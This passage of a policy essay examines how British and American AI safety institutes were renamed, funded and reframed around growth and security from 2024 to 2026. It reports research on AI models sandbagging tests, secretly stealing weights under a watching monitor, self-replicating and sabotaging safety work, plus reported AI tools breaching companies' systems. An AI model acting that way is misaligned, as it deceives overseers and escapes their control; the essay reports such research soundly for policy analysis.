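| £10m from AISI's budget for early-stage projects | An £11m fund set up by DSIT |
| A study of obstacles to the market | DSIT's 2024 survey and the research behind the roadmap |
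| £50m in prizes and similar payments | A £100m procurement scheme, with AI-agent security as one of four topics |

In November 2024 binding rules still seemed likely, as DSIT repeated the government's promise to introduce requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. But the roadmap of September 2025 contained no timetable for compulsory standards. Instead, the government decided to begin by building an AI assurance profession. The consortium would write a code of ethics, list the skills that assurance workers need, and work out what information they should be able to ask for. Certification or registration of individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors.

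The government had considered two stricter options, certifying the methods that assurance firms use and accrediting the firms themselves, but judged the market too immature for either. Technical standards were still developing, and certifying a method too early might suggest that experts agreed on it when they did not. This is a sensible reason to wait, and Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had also said that DSIT's guidance was not ready to become law. But they wanted a deadline, with compulsory standards due in 2027.

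Without a legal duty, firms buy the assurance they already want. DSIT found that most customers wanted to protect their reputations. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 35% with red teaming, one of the main ways to find out whether a model can be made to do something dangerous. *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025), from the British technology trade body techUK, covers assurance in policing and the courts, finance, education, health and defence. Its examples include facial recognition, bias audits and clinical safety. These checks are worthwhile, and in defence they include attacking a system as an enemy would, but hardly any would reveal that a general-purpose model could help to make a biological weapon.

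techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) summarises a study which found that both supply of and demand for AI assurance were still limited in that sector, even though failures there can cost lives and buyers should be unusually willing to pay.

DSIT's research gives some support to the idea that assurance raises trust. The department held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who wanted simple signals such as a familiar brand or a quality mark. They cared about who did the checking and would not trust a profit-seeking developer to assure its own product. But the sample was small, and focus groups can show only what people say they would trust. The government also left the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope, so consumers who want a quality mark will get, at best, a product that a registered professional has helped to assure.

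A mark could also mislead, because a bad tool can raise trust as much as a good one, at least until something goes wrong. The UK government cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

### The £11 million fund

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is the part of the roadmap most relevant to catastrophic risk. It is meant to pay for new ways to identify and address the dangers of "high-capability AI systems". In explaining the fund, the UK government wrote that AI matching or exceeding humans at most cognitive tasks looked increasingly likely in the near future. It also admitted that investors had little incentive to fund the necessary research. Although officials expected the market to grow, they were therefore not relying on it to produce these tools.

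The fund is slightly larger than the £10 million that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted from AISI, but less than a fifth of the £60 million they proposed in total. It also covers more than advanced AI. The government said it might use some of the money to pilot assurance alongside new AI products to encourage adoption, and such a pilot could easily resemble an audit of a retailer's chatbot.

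It is unclear what the fund has paid for. Applications were due to open in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists the fund as active and describes its aims, but names no project that has received money. So far, the fund is better evidence of officials' thinking than of what British firms have built.

The government has put more money into buying technology. Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) describes four competitions that opened on 1 September, on health service productivity, efficient computing, defence and the security of AI agents. As with the proposed prizes, the state sets a problem and offers to be an early customer. However, the competitions are for technology past the early research stage, which excludes most of the alignment work on the 2024 list. The competition on agents is the most relevant to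 catastrophic risk, because commercial and public interests overlap there.

### A new role for the safety institute

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, published in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) proposed a way to make AISI central to this market. They worried about the institute's dependence on early access to American models. That September, the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, but the institute had no power to require it.

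The think tank's remedy was for the institute to "anchor" the assurance industry. Several other national institutes already use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. If Inspect became the industry standard, new firms would spend less on building their own tools. The institute could also help write the requirements for firms that check AI in critical national infrastructure. The national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them, giving public bodies a list of suppliers to hire.

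Cavanaugh and Camilleri used the familiar figures but presented them slightly more favourably. They repeated the $276 billion, linking to the think tank rather than to Juniper, and moved the government's forecast from 2035 to 2030. They also credited £1 billion a year and 12,500 jobs to an ecosystem that had grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit. Those totals cover all 524 firms in DSIT's survey, most of which develop AI or offer assurance only as a sideline. The survey excluded non-profit bodies such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Cavanaugh and Camilleri give as an example of the ecosystem.

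The case for the proposal does not depend on those numbers, though. Its main attraction is that people who test for dangerous capabilities would help decide what a competent check involves. An auditor following the institute's requirements might have to look for a danger that no customer had asked about. Government contracts would supply some of the demand that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had hoped to create by law, but a developer that does not want government contracts could ignore the requirements.

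Institute specialists who help assurance firms qualify for hospital or power-grid contracts would have less time to test whether the next model can help with weapons, and the £1 billion industry would have good commercial reasons to ask for more of their time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's staff and argue that it should not become a research funder, which is nearly the opposite of the 2024 proposal to spend £10 million of its budget on start-ups. They also accept that ministers would have to widen its remit beyond security research.

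## The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2025

Ministers had tied the AI Safety Institute to economic growth well before anyone suggested building an industry around it. On 14 February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and promised it would make the public more confident about using AI. The institute expanded its work on loss of control over the rest of the year, although some observers had concluded that it would stop studying the subject. Government press releases rarely mentioned this work. Ministers also shelved the law that would have put the institute on a statutory footing.

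### Safety in the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK government had published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) a month earlier. The plan has a section on regulation, safety and assurance, though some press coverage wrongly claimed that it never mentioned safety. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan for ministers, recommended that they "continue to support and grow" the institute so that it could do more research on evaluations, foundational safety and society's resilience. He also asked for significant investment in assurance tools, partly through the institute's grants.

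The claim is closer to the truth about the press release that launched the plan, the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025). In it, the prime minister, the chancellor, Kyle and Clifford all praise AI without using the word "safety", though the word does appear in a compliment from the head of Salesforce's British business. Officials also complain of "blockers" who had got in the way of growth.

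Clifford justified safety work mainly by its economic value. He argued that good regulation and assurance could "fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI", and cited Britain's cybersecurity industry as a precedent. He valued the institute partly as a "growing source of international influence". He also wrote that the government must protect citizens from the most significant risks, but he did not describe those risks there. He thought investing too little in AI was much riskier than investing too much.

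The TechRepublic article *UK's New AI Action Plan* summarized the plan more fairly than the false claim did, finding "relatively few nods to AI safety" compared with the measures to boost innovation. Hersey (2025) wrote in *UK's plan for AI-led change leaves regulatory future less clear* that safety and the legislation for it seemed to have "taken a back seat".

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) was stronger on safety than the plan itself. In it, ministers promised to consult on a law to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models. They also intended to give the institute a legal basis in an Act of Parliament, and gave spring 2025 as the date for acting on this part of the plan.

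### The announcement of 14 February

The press release about the new name was headlined *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The headline presented security as a means to economic growth and to the Plan for Change, the Labour government's overall programme. Most of the text, however, is about crime and national security. It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

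The growth argument, about confidence and uptake, takes up one paragraph. The government did not explain how testing whether a model could help someone make chemical weapons would persuade a business to use it. The testing might reassure a business that somebody competent had checked the model, but only if the business was already worried about chemical weapons.

The government also wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This would have pleased the Trump administration, which disliked AI rules and diversity programmes. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) saw the change as part of a British strategy of falling into line with Washington.

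The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how Claude could improve public services and science. The government hoped to sign similar agreements with other companies. According to The Stack's *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance*, the agreement was not legally binding, and the institute had tested Claude before release only a few months earlier. The government therefore had an economic partnership with a company whose products it also tested.

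The press release did not mention loss of control, though Kyle had raised it in his Munich speech that day. Someone who read only the press release could easily think the institute had dropped the issue. Meyer wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok".

### What Kyle told Parliament

Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He repeated his claim from Munich that Britain could not achieve the promised growth without mitigating AI's risks. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

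Kyle gave the same warning in a letter (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. In both documents the warning comes near the end, after weapons and fraud. But ministers are accountable to Parliament for such statements, so the letter is better evidence of the institute's mandate than a press release.

They are weaker evidence for the economic claim. The section of Clifford's plan on what holds back AI adoption by private firms mentions skills and possible regulatory barriers but not distrust. Public trust comes up in the pages on regulation. If growth were impossible without the institute's work, the plan should have listed distrust prominently among the barriers to adoption.

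### Had the work changed?

Kyle promised in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, answered critics by saying that the "Institute's focus from the start has been on security."

Hogarth was largely right about the most severe risks. The institute was already concerned with security before it was renamed in February 2025. *Our First Year*, an earlier review by Ilott and Leung, begins with the Bletchley summit's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and a forecast from Britain's cyber agency that AI would make cyberattacks worse.

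His reply was less convincing on social harms. Meyer pointed out that Rishi Sunak's government had asked the institute to study how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport and emergency services. The institute had invited grant applications on these subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the new approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

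Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department would deal with bias through its work on assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. But neither programme had the institute's early access to leading models, and most assurance was voluntary.

The institute continued to study some social harms. Its May 2025 research agenda included a new programme on "societal resilience", covering overreliance on AI, job losses, and markets made unstable by AI agents reacting to one another. Another team studied manipulation and emotional attachment. The list of large-scale social risks that the institute planned to model did not include bias, so the critics were right about bias but too pessimistic about social harms in general.

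Kyle also added to the institute's work while promising that it would stay the same. Besides creating the criminal misuse team, he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models, which anyone can download. His promise is also hard to reconcile with what the institute's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in December about a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name" (Beaumont, *Our 2025 year in review*).

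Khlaaf (2025), the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected instead that the partnership with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards military uses of AI. She argued that the most capable models have security flaws and that an enemy might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating these dangers but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to models being approved for defence before they were ready.

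The February documents give little support to the idea that the institute would approve military systems. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute worked with the defence laboratory to assess what advanced AI could do in sciences with both peaceful and harmful uses. But Khlaaf also wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", and the Anthropic agreement gave her good reason to, because officials who hope a company will help them transform public services may not want to publish embarrassing findings about it.

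### Loss of control in the research programme

In March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* advertised jobs in two teams working to counter loss of control. Researchers in AI control assume that a system might deliberately work against its operators, and they look for monitoring and restrictions that would still work if it did. Alignment researchers try to build systems that would not attempt harm. The institute also offered academics and non-profit organisations grants of up to £200,000 for work on safety and security.

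The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* followed on 6 May, according to techUK (2025). It opens with the government's economic argument that AI is central to the plan for growth and that its security risks "must be addressed to build public trust and ensure safe adoption". But the technical sections include much of what people worried about catastrophe would want a government to study.

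One team had built 50 tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, the AI has a legitimate job but must also secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, while another model watches for theft. The team also planned to study "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in tests. A model could hide its abilities when it recognises a test, wait until after the testing period to misbehave, or misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch.

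The control team focused on AI systems used inside the companies that develop them, because these systems may have access to sensitive code and computers. It built simulated company environments in which a model does ordinary programming while trying to steal weights or passwords, run unauthorised copies of itself, or sabotage safety research. Researchers could see which safeguards stopped the model.

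The institute also sketched a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent used inside a company. The argument that the agent will not leak sensitive data depends on three claims:

- the testers have brought out the agent's full ability to steal data;
- the safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in testing;
- the company is cautious when it uses the test results to predict what will happen in real use.

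A sandbagging model would undermine the first claim, because the testers would underestimate what it could do.

The alignment team started from the premise that there are "no known reliable methods" to stop sufficiently capable systems from getting round safeguards and causing harm. It wanted to find ways to keep AI honest even if AI became far more intelligent than people. The day after the agenda came out, the AI Security Institute said the team was concerned with systems that pursue seriously harmful actions by themselves and "are not under human control".

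After the renaming, the programme therefore still covered loss of control in considerable technical detail. The trust argument probably did little to keep it there. A retailer worried about its chatbot does not need a method for overseeing a superintelligence, and the institute did not claim that it did. The economic argument in the introduction linked the research to the government's priorities but did not determine what most of the teams studied.

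### Staff, money and access to models

The government announced no cut to the institute's budget when it changed the name, and the institute was still hiring.

The institute also kept its access to models. Beaumont wrote in December that it had tested more than 30 leading systems since its creation, and more in 2025 than ever before. Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in the companies' protections against biological misuse. Khlaaf's worry about partnerships was reasonable, but the institute still found faults in Anthropic's products despite its agreement with the company.

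City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that the institute could not directly examine the weights or training data of the models it tested from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the institute said it sometimes got more than an ordinary customer would, including special access to tools for retraining models and early versions of an Anthropic safeguard.

By the end of the year the government also had agreements with OpenAI, Cohere and Google DeepMind. Beaumont wrote that the agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all contained commitments to work with the institute. Economic partnership may therefore have helped the testers by giving companies another reason to cooperate, but it also made the government more dependent on their goodwill.

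### How ministers sold the Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research on alignment and control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that researchers could get grants and computing power, and that venture capital would be available for "commercial alignment solutions". The government called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time".

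The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* links the Alignment Project to both human control of AI and the Plan for Change. Kyle told reporters that alignment was central to "protecting our national security and unlocking the benefits of AI", according to City AM. He defined alignment as "making systems behave as we want them to" (Government Transformation, *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*).

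Kyle's definition suits both a company that wants reliable software and a researcher who fears extinction. It allowed a minister responsible for growth to support work on loss of control without arguing that disaster was likely. This is the best example from 2025 of the reframing helping to justify funding for work on catastrophic risk, although nobody can tell whether Kyle would have refused the money without it. The pitch was still in use in 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined and total funding passed £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described alignment as "building public trust" in technologies that were creating jobs.

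The offer of venture capital resembles the think-tank plan to sell alignment research as a product. Much alignment research has no obvious customer, so the project's grants still mattered more for reducing catastrophic risk.

### The missing AI bill

Legal powers were the weakest of the five signs. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for legislation, Labour pledged to legislate on the most powerful models. Six months later the law firm Bird & Bird, in *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?*, saw nothing in Clifford's plan to suggest that the pledge had changed. Ministers were still promising a consultation by spring.

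They did not keep to that timetable. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* cited anonymous Labour sources who had told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, described the delay as indefinite. On the day of the renaming, Coulter's *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand* (2025) had already noted that Labour had stepped away from calls to regulate AI. By the end of 2025 the institute still had no statutory basis.

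In January, ministers had defended the proposed law partly on economic grounds, saying it would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". If the anonymous sources were right, ministers came to think that good relations with Washington mattered more. As in Brussels, policymakers could easily abandon the economic case for regulation once delay seemed better for growth.

### The December report and its press release

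The AI Security Institute published its first public assessment of trends in advanced AI, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025. The report warns that loss of control over AI could, in the worst case, be "catastrophic" and "irreversible". On 11 simplified tests of the skills needed for self-replication, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at early steps, such as getting money and renting computers, than at copying themselves onto those computers and staying there. The institute thought the models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world.

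The institute also confirmed that some models could sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for spontaneous sandbagging and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming. But in a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. The researchers admitted that their monitors might be missing other cases.

The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, omits much of this. It does not use the phrase "loss of control" or mention self-replication or sandbagging, and refers instead to "early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments". It adds that no model showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the tests, but leaves out the institute's caveat about its monitors. It does, however, state that tracking these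 early signs is essential.

Narayan, the AI minister, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of AI policy, so that Britain could gain AI's benefits for growth and public services "while keeping trust and safety front and centre". The press release also reported that universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting round a model's safety rules, now took several hours to find instead of minutes, "a roughly 40-fold improvement". The institute's own claim was narrower, since it had compared two models released six months apart on certain kinds of malicious request. It found that safeguards varied widely between companies and that more capable models were not reliably better protected, because protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer had made.

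A business choosing between AI models would want to know which developers had made that effort. But the institute chose not to compare named models or companies, so a buyer could not use the report to pick the better-protected product. Anonymity probably helped the institute keep the companies' cooperation, which it needed to test their models. It also made the report much less useful for increasing confidence in AI than for warning officials about what the technology could do.

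## How the United States recast its AI safety institute

The American institute made the economic argument most concisely. In November 2024, Raimondo said that safety breeds trust, trust speeds adoption and adoption leads to innovation. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the institute would soon answer to people with no stake in that argument. Within seven months, they had removed "safety" from its name.

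Raimondo also gave an economic reason for the institute's work, saying it would avoid the risk of "overly burdensome regulation". A developer might well prefer voluntary testing to a law, whatever its customers thought of AI. But this reason weakens as the threat of a law shrinks, as it did in January 2025 when Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

Elsewhere in the speech, Raimondo went further than the slogan, saying that if nobody could certify a system as safe, "it shouldn't be released". The institute had no power to enforce that, and it tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies had agreed. Euronews (2024) quoted an expert who saw "no reason to believe that we'll be doing a 180" on the institute's work under Trump. That prediction turned out to be roughly right about the technical work, but the official reasons for doing it changed much more.

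### Vance in Paris

The new vice-president, JD Vance, described the administration's priorities at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said that the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

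Raimondo thought that safety work created trust. Vance also talked about trust, but he told the Europeans that trust between partners required rules that fostered AI instead of strangling it. He meant trust between countries, not a customer's trust in a product. Still, he also wanted American AI to be "the partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses, and someone who agreed with Raimondo could have offered independent testing as a reason to buy American.

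Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance's concession that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". The speech left room for some safety work, provided it could be justified on grounds other than caution.

### A new name and a new list of tasks

Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise of national security". In the same announcement, he used national security as a reason for tests, promising that CAISI would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards".

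The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and help guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

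Much of the work on catastrophic misuse survived. Loss of control is not among the examples, and officials can easily use the word "demonstrable" to justify leaving it out, since nobody can demonstrate such an event before it happens. Searching a Chinese model for concealed behaviour takes some of the same skills as checking whether any model is deceiving its testers, but a team assigned to search Chinese models has no particular reason to check American ones.

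Some advocates of regulation took the change calmly. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie responded for the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and crediting support from both parties, industry groups and the public.

### Safety research in the AI Action Plan

Seven weeks later the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) for winning what it considered a race with China. The plan endorsed the claim that distrust holds back adoption, which Clifford's list of barriers for British firms had left out. It identified "limited and slow adoption" as the main obstacle to getting the full benefit of AI. It listed distrust or poor understanding of the technology first among the reasons that sectors such as healthcare were slow to adopt AI, followed by complex regulation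 and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

America's AI Action Plan called for a "try-first" culture in American industry. It proposed places where companies could try out AI under a regulator's supervision, national standards for particular industries, and measurements of how much AI raised productivity. These proposals might reassure a hospital, but none of them involves checking whether a model can help make a weapon.

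The passage on interpretability, control and robustness is much closer to what safety researchers want. Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when somebody tries to make it fail. Officials reasoned that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. This makes advanced AI hard to use in defence or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". Officials concluded that fundamental breakthroughs in these areas would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security.

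They recommended a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's funder of ambitious technology, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. They also wanted a hackathon in which academics would test systems for transparency, control and security flaws. LawAI, a think tank on law and advanced AI, judged that each interpretability recommendation would likely help secure the most capable models.

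This is the most convincing American example of the adoption argument supporting work on catastrophic risk. Unlike the retailer in the earlier example, which wanted correct answers about refunds, an army wants to know whether a system will behave unexpectedly in a rare situation that nobody rehearsed. A researcher who fears loss of control wants to know the same thing. But success would lead the army to use AI for more dangerous tasks. Bengio and colleagues explained that loss of control requires a setting that gives a system the opportunity. Weapons and intelligence networks are among the worst such settings.

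Elsewhere the plan justifies evaluations as a way to measure reliability in regulated industries. The case for testing models for catastrophic misuse is in another chapter and does not mention customers or adoption. Officials apparently did not think these tests needed a commercial justification. CAISI was to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Officials argued that the dangerous capabilities of American models showed what foreign adversaries would soon have.

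The plan's strictest safety measure would require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of accepting suppliers' assurances. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan's 103 recommendations, found no new government-wide rule with such enforcement by late August 2026, although an older and weaker screening framework still applied.

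### The institute before and after

| | AI Safety Institute, late 2024 | CAISI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Risks to national security and public safety | "Demonstrable" security risks and foreign AI |
| Annual appropriation | $10m | $10m |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. House members seeking more money for CAISI's parent agency noted that Congress had given the agency $55 million for AI research and measurement, including CAISI's $10 million (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). IFP, an innovation policy think tank, puts CAISI's budget for the year at about $15 million, counting a loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute has a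 budget more than five times that size.

IFP also estimated the staff and computing costs of CAISI's assignments. It found that even a minimal version of the agency, which ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The Action Plan had told agencies, including CAISI, to recruit leading AI researchers, but a small agency on a flat budget would probably struggle to compete for many of them. Raimondo had already admitted that government work paid less than the private sector.

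CAISI may get more money under a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House science committee approved unanimously. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law and $20 million a year, though Obernolte told officials that it needed closer to $100 million.

CAISI's access to models improved. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This amount of testing suggests that the agency still took safety seriously.

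The public learned little from it about American products. The evaluations the Wilson Center lists cover three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 evaluation was a preliminary assessment of its hacking abilities, conducted with Britain's institute. These evaluations might discourage an American company from using a Chinese model, but they would not help it choose between two American ones. The Wilson Center also could not find evidence of how federal agencies used the findings.

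### Mythos and the June order

In March 2026, Anthropic's leaders described their new model, Mythos, to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the talks who spoke to the Wilson Center. The company held back a full public release because of the model's hacking abilities, and first gave it to selected organisations that could look for flaws in their own software.

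The White House prepared an executive order on advanced models and invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly called it off. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the text that Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the official wording, under which the system works like this:

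1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access and can repair their defences.

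All of this is voluntary for developers, and Trump added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The opening paragraphs still promise innovation, investment and faster adoption. But the order uses the word "trust" only in the phrase "trusted partners", and it justifies government action on the grounds that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations".

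The order does not name CAISI. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the commerce secretary has a consulting role through CAISI's parent agency, and the May draft did not include even that. The institute had spent more than two years learning to test models for the government, but when the subject became urgent, the president put intelligence agencies in charge.

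Officials then told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo. The officials were worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed findings about a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers. But secret findings cannot reassure American customers, just as Britain's could not reassure British customers.

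Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the reported pause. In a statement published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that the ability to evaluate leading models would "only become more critical" as every sector of the economy took up AI. The adoption argument still had support in the president's party, though Budd was using it against the president's officials.

### What the secret tests leave out

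Outside experts objected to the design. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. These centres already work with the security agencies and take no money from the developers whose models they would judge.

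The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, worried about whether the three agencies responsible for the tests could run them. One of the three, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials under Trump.

Officials finished the details of the voluntary tests at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted that this was days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The June order had set a 60-day deadline that ran out on 1 August, two days before the announcement, so the breaches probably did not prompt the tests. In September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

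The breaches do show a gap in the order, which covers only what a model can do in a cyberattack. Measuring skill alone won't reveal whether a model tends to break into companies nobody told it to attack, which is a separate problem from hacking well when a criminal asks. The threshold also leaves out biological weapons, even though officials were reportedly worried about them.

Trump issued a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI on 5 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* highlights a new requirement for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across national security, which departed from earlier guidance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) emphasises the instruction to adopt AI faster and dismisses the language on rights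 as lip service. The two readings are compatible, because the memorandum orders both more testing and faster adoption. This follows the logic of the Action Plan, which had recommended understanding AI better in order to use it more widely in defence.

### A task force and some guardrails

On 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

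The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). This is a wider audience than the June order was meant for, and a consumer regulator has a reason to care whether people trust AI. But an intelligence chief leads the task force, and weeks earlier the White House had delayed British testers' access to new models.

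Trump's own remarks that autumn were mixed. In early November, Reuters reported, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Voluntary testing is consistent with these remarks, but a legal duty to pass a test before release would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to robust regulation.

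### Growth or security?

The timing suggests that security concerns drove the change more than the argument about growth did. Raimondo had linked safety to adoption and growth in November 2024, and the Action Plan repeated part of her argument the following July, yet CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million. The order on testing came within three months of the conversations about Mythos. Also in June, according to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily used export controls to limit access to the model outside the United States after Anthropic's partners reported ways to get round its safeguards. A government interested only in growth would probably not have cut off a leading American company's foreign customers.

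Security concerns may not fully explain why the institute lasted until 2026. CAISI had completed most of its 40 evaluations before the Mythos order, and its agreements with developers gave officials a starting point. Perhaps it survived because it had become a centre for "innovation" that industry found useful, but concern about China and biological weapons might have protected it under any name. Lutnick gave both reasons in the same announcement, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

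Growth arguments influenced the June order mainly by limiting it. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. BGR reports that some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed allows 30.

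## The AI summits and the appeal to countries that buy AI

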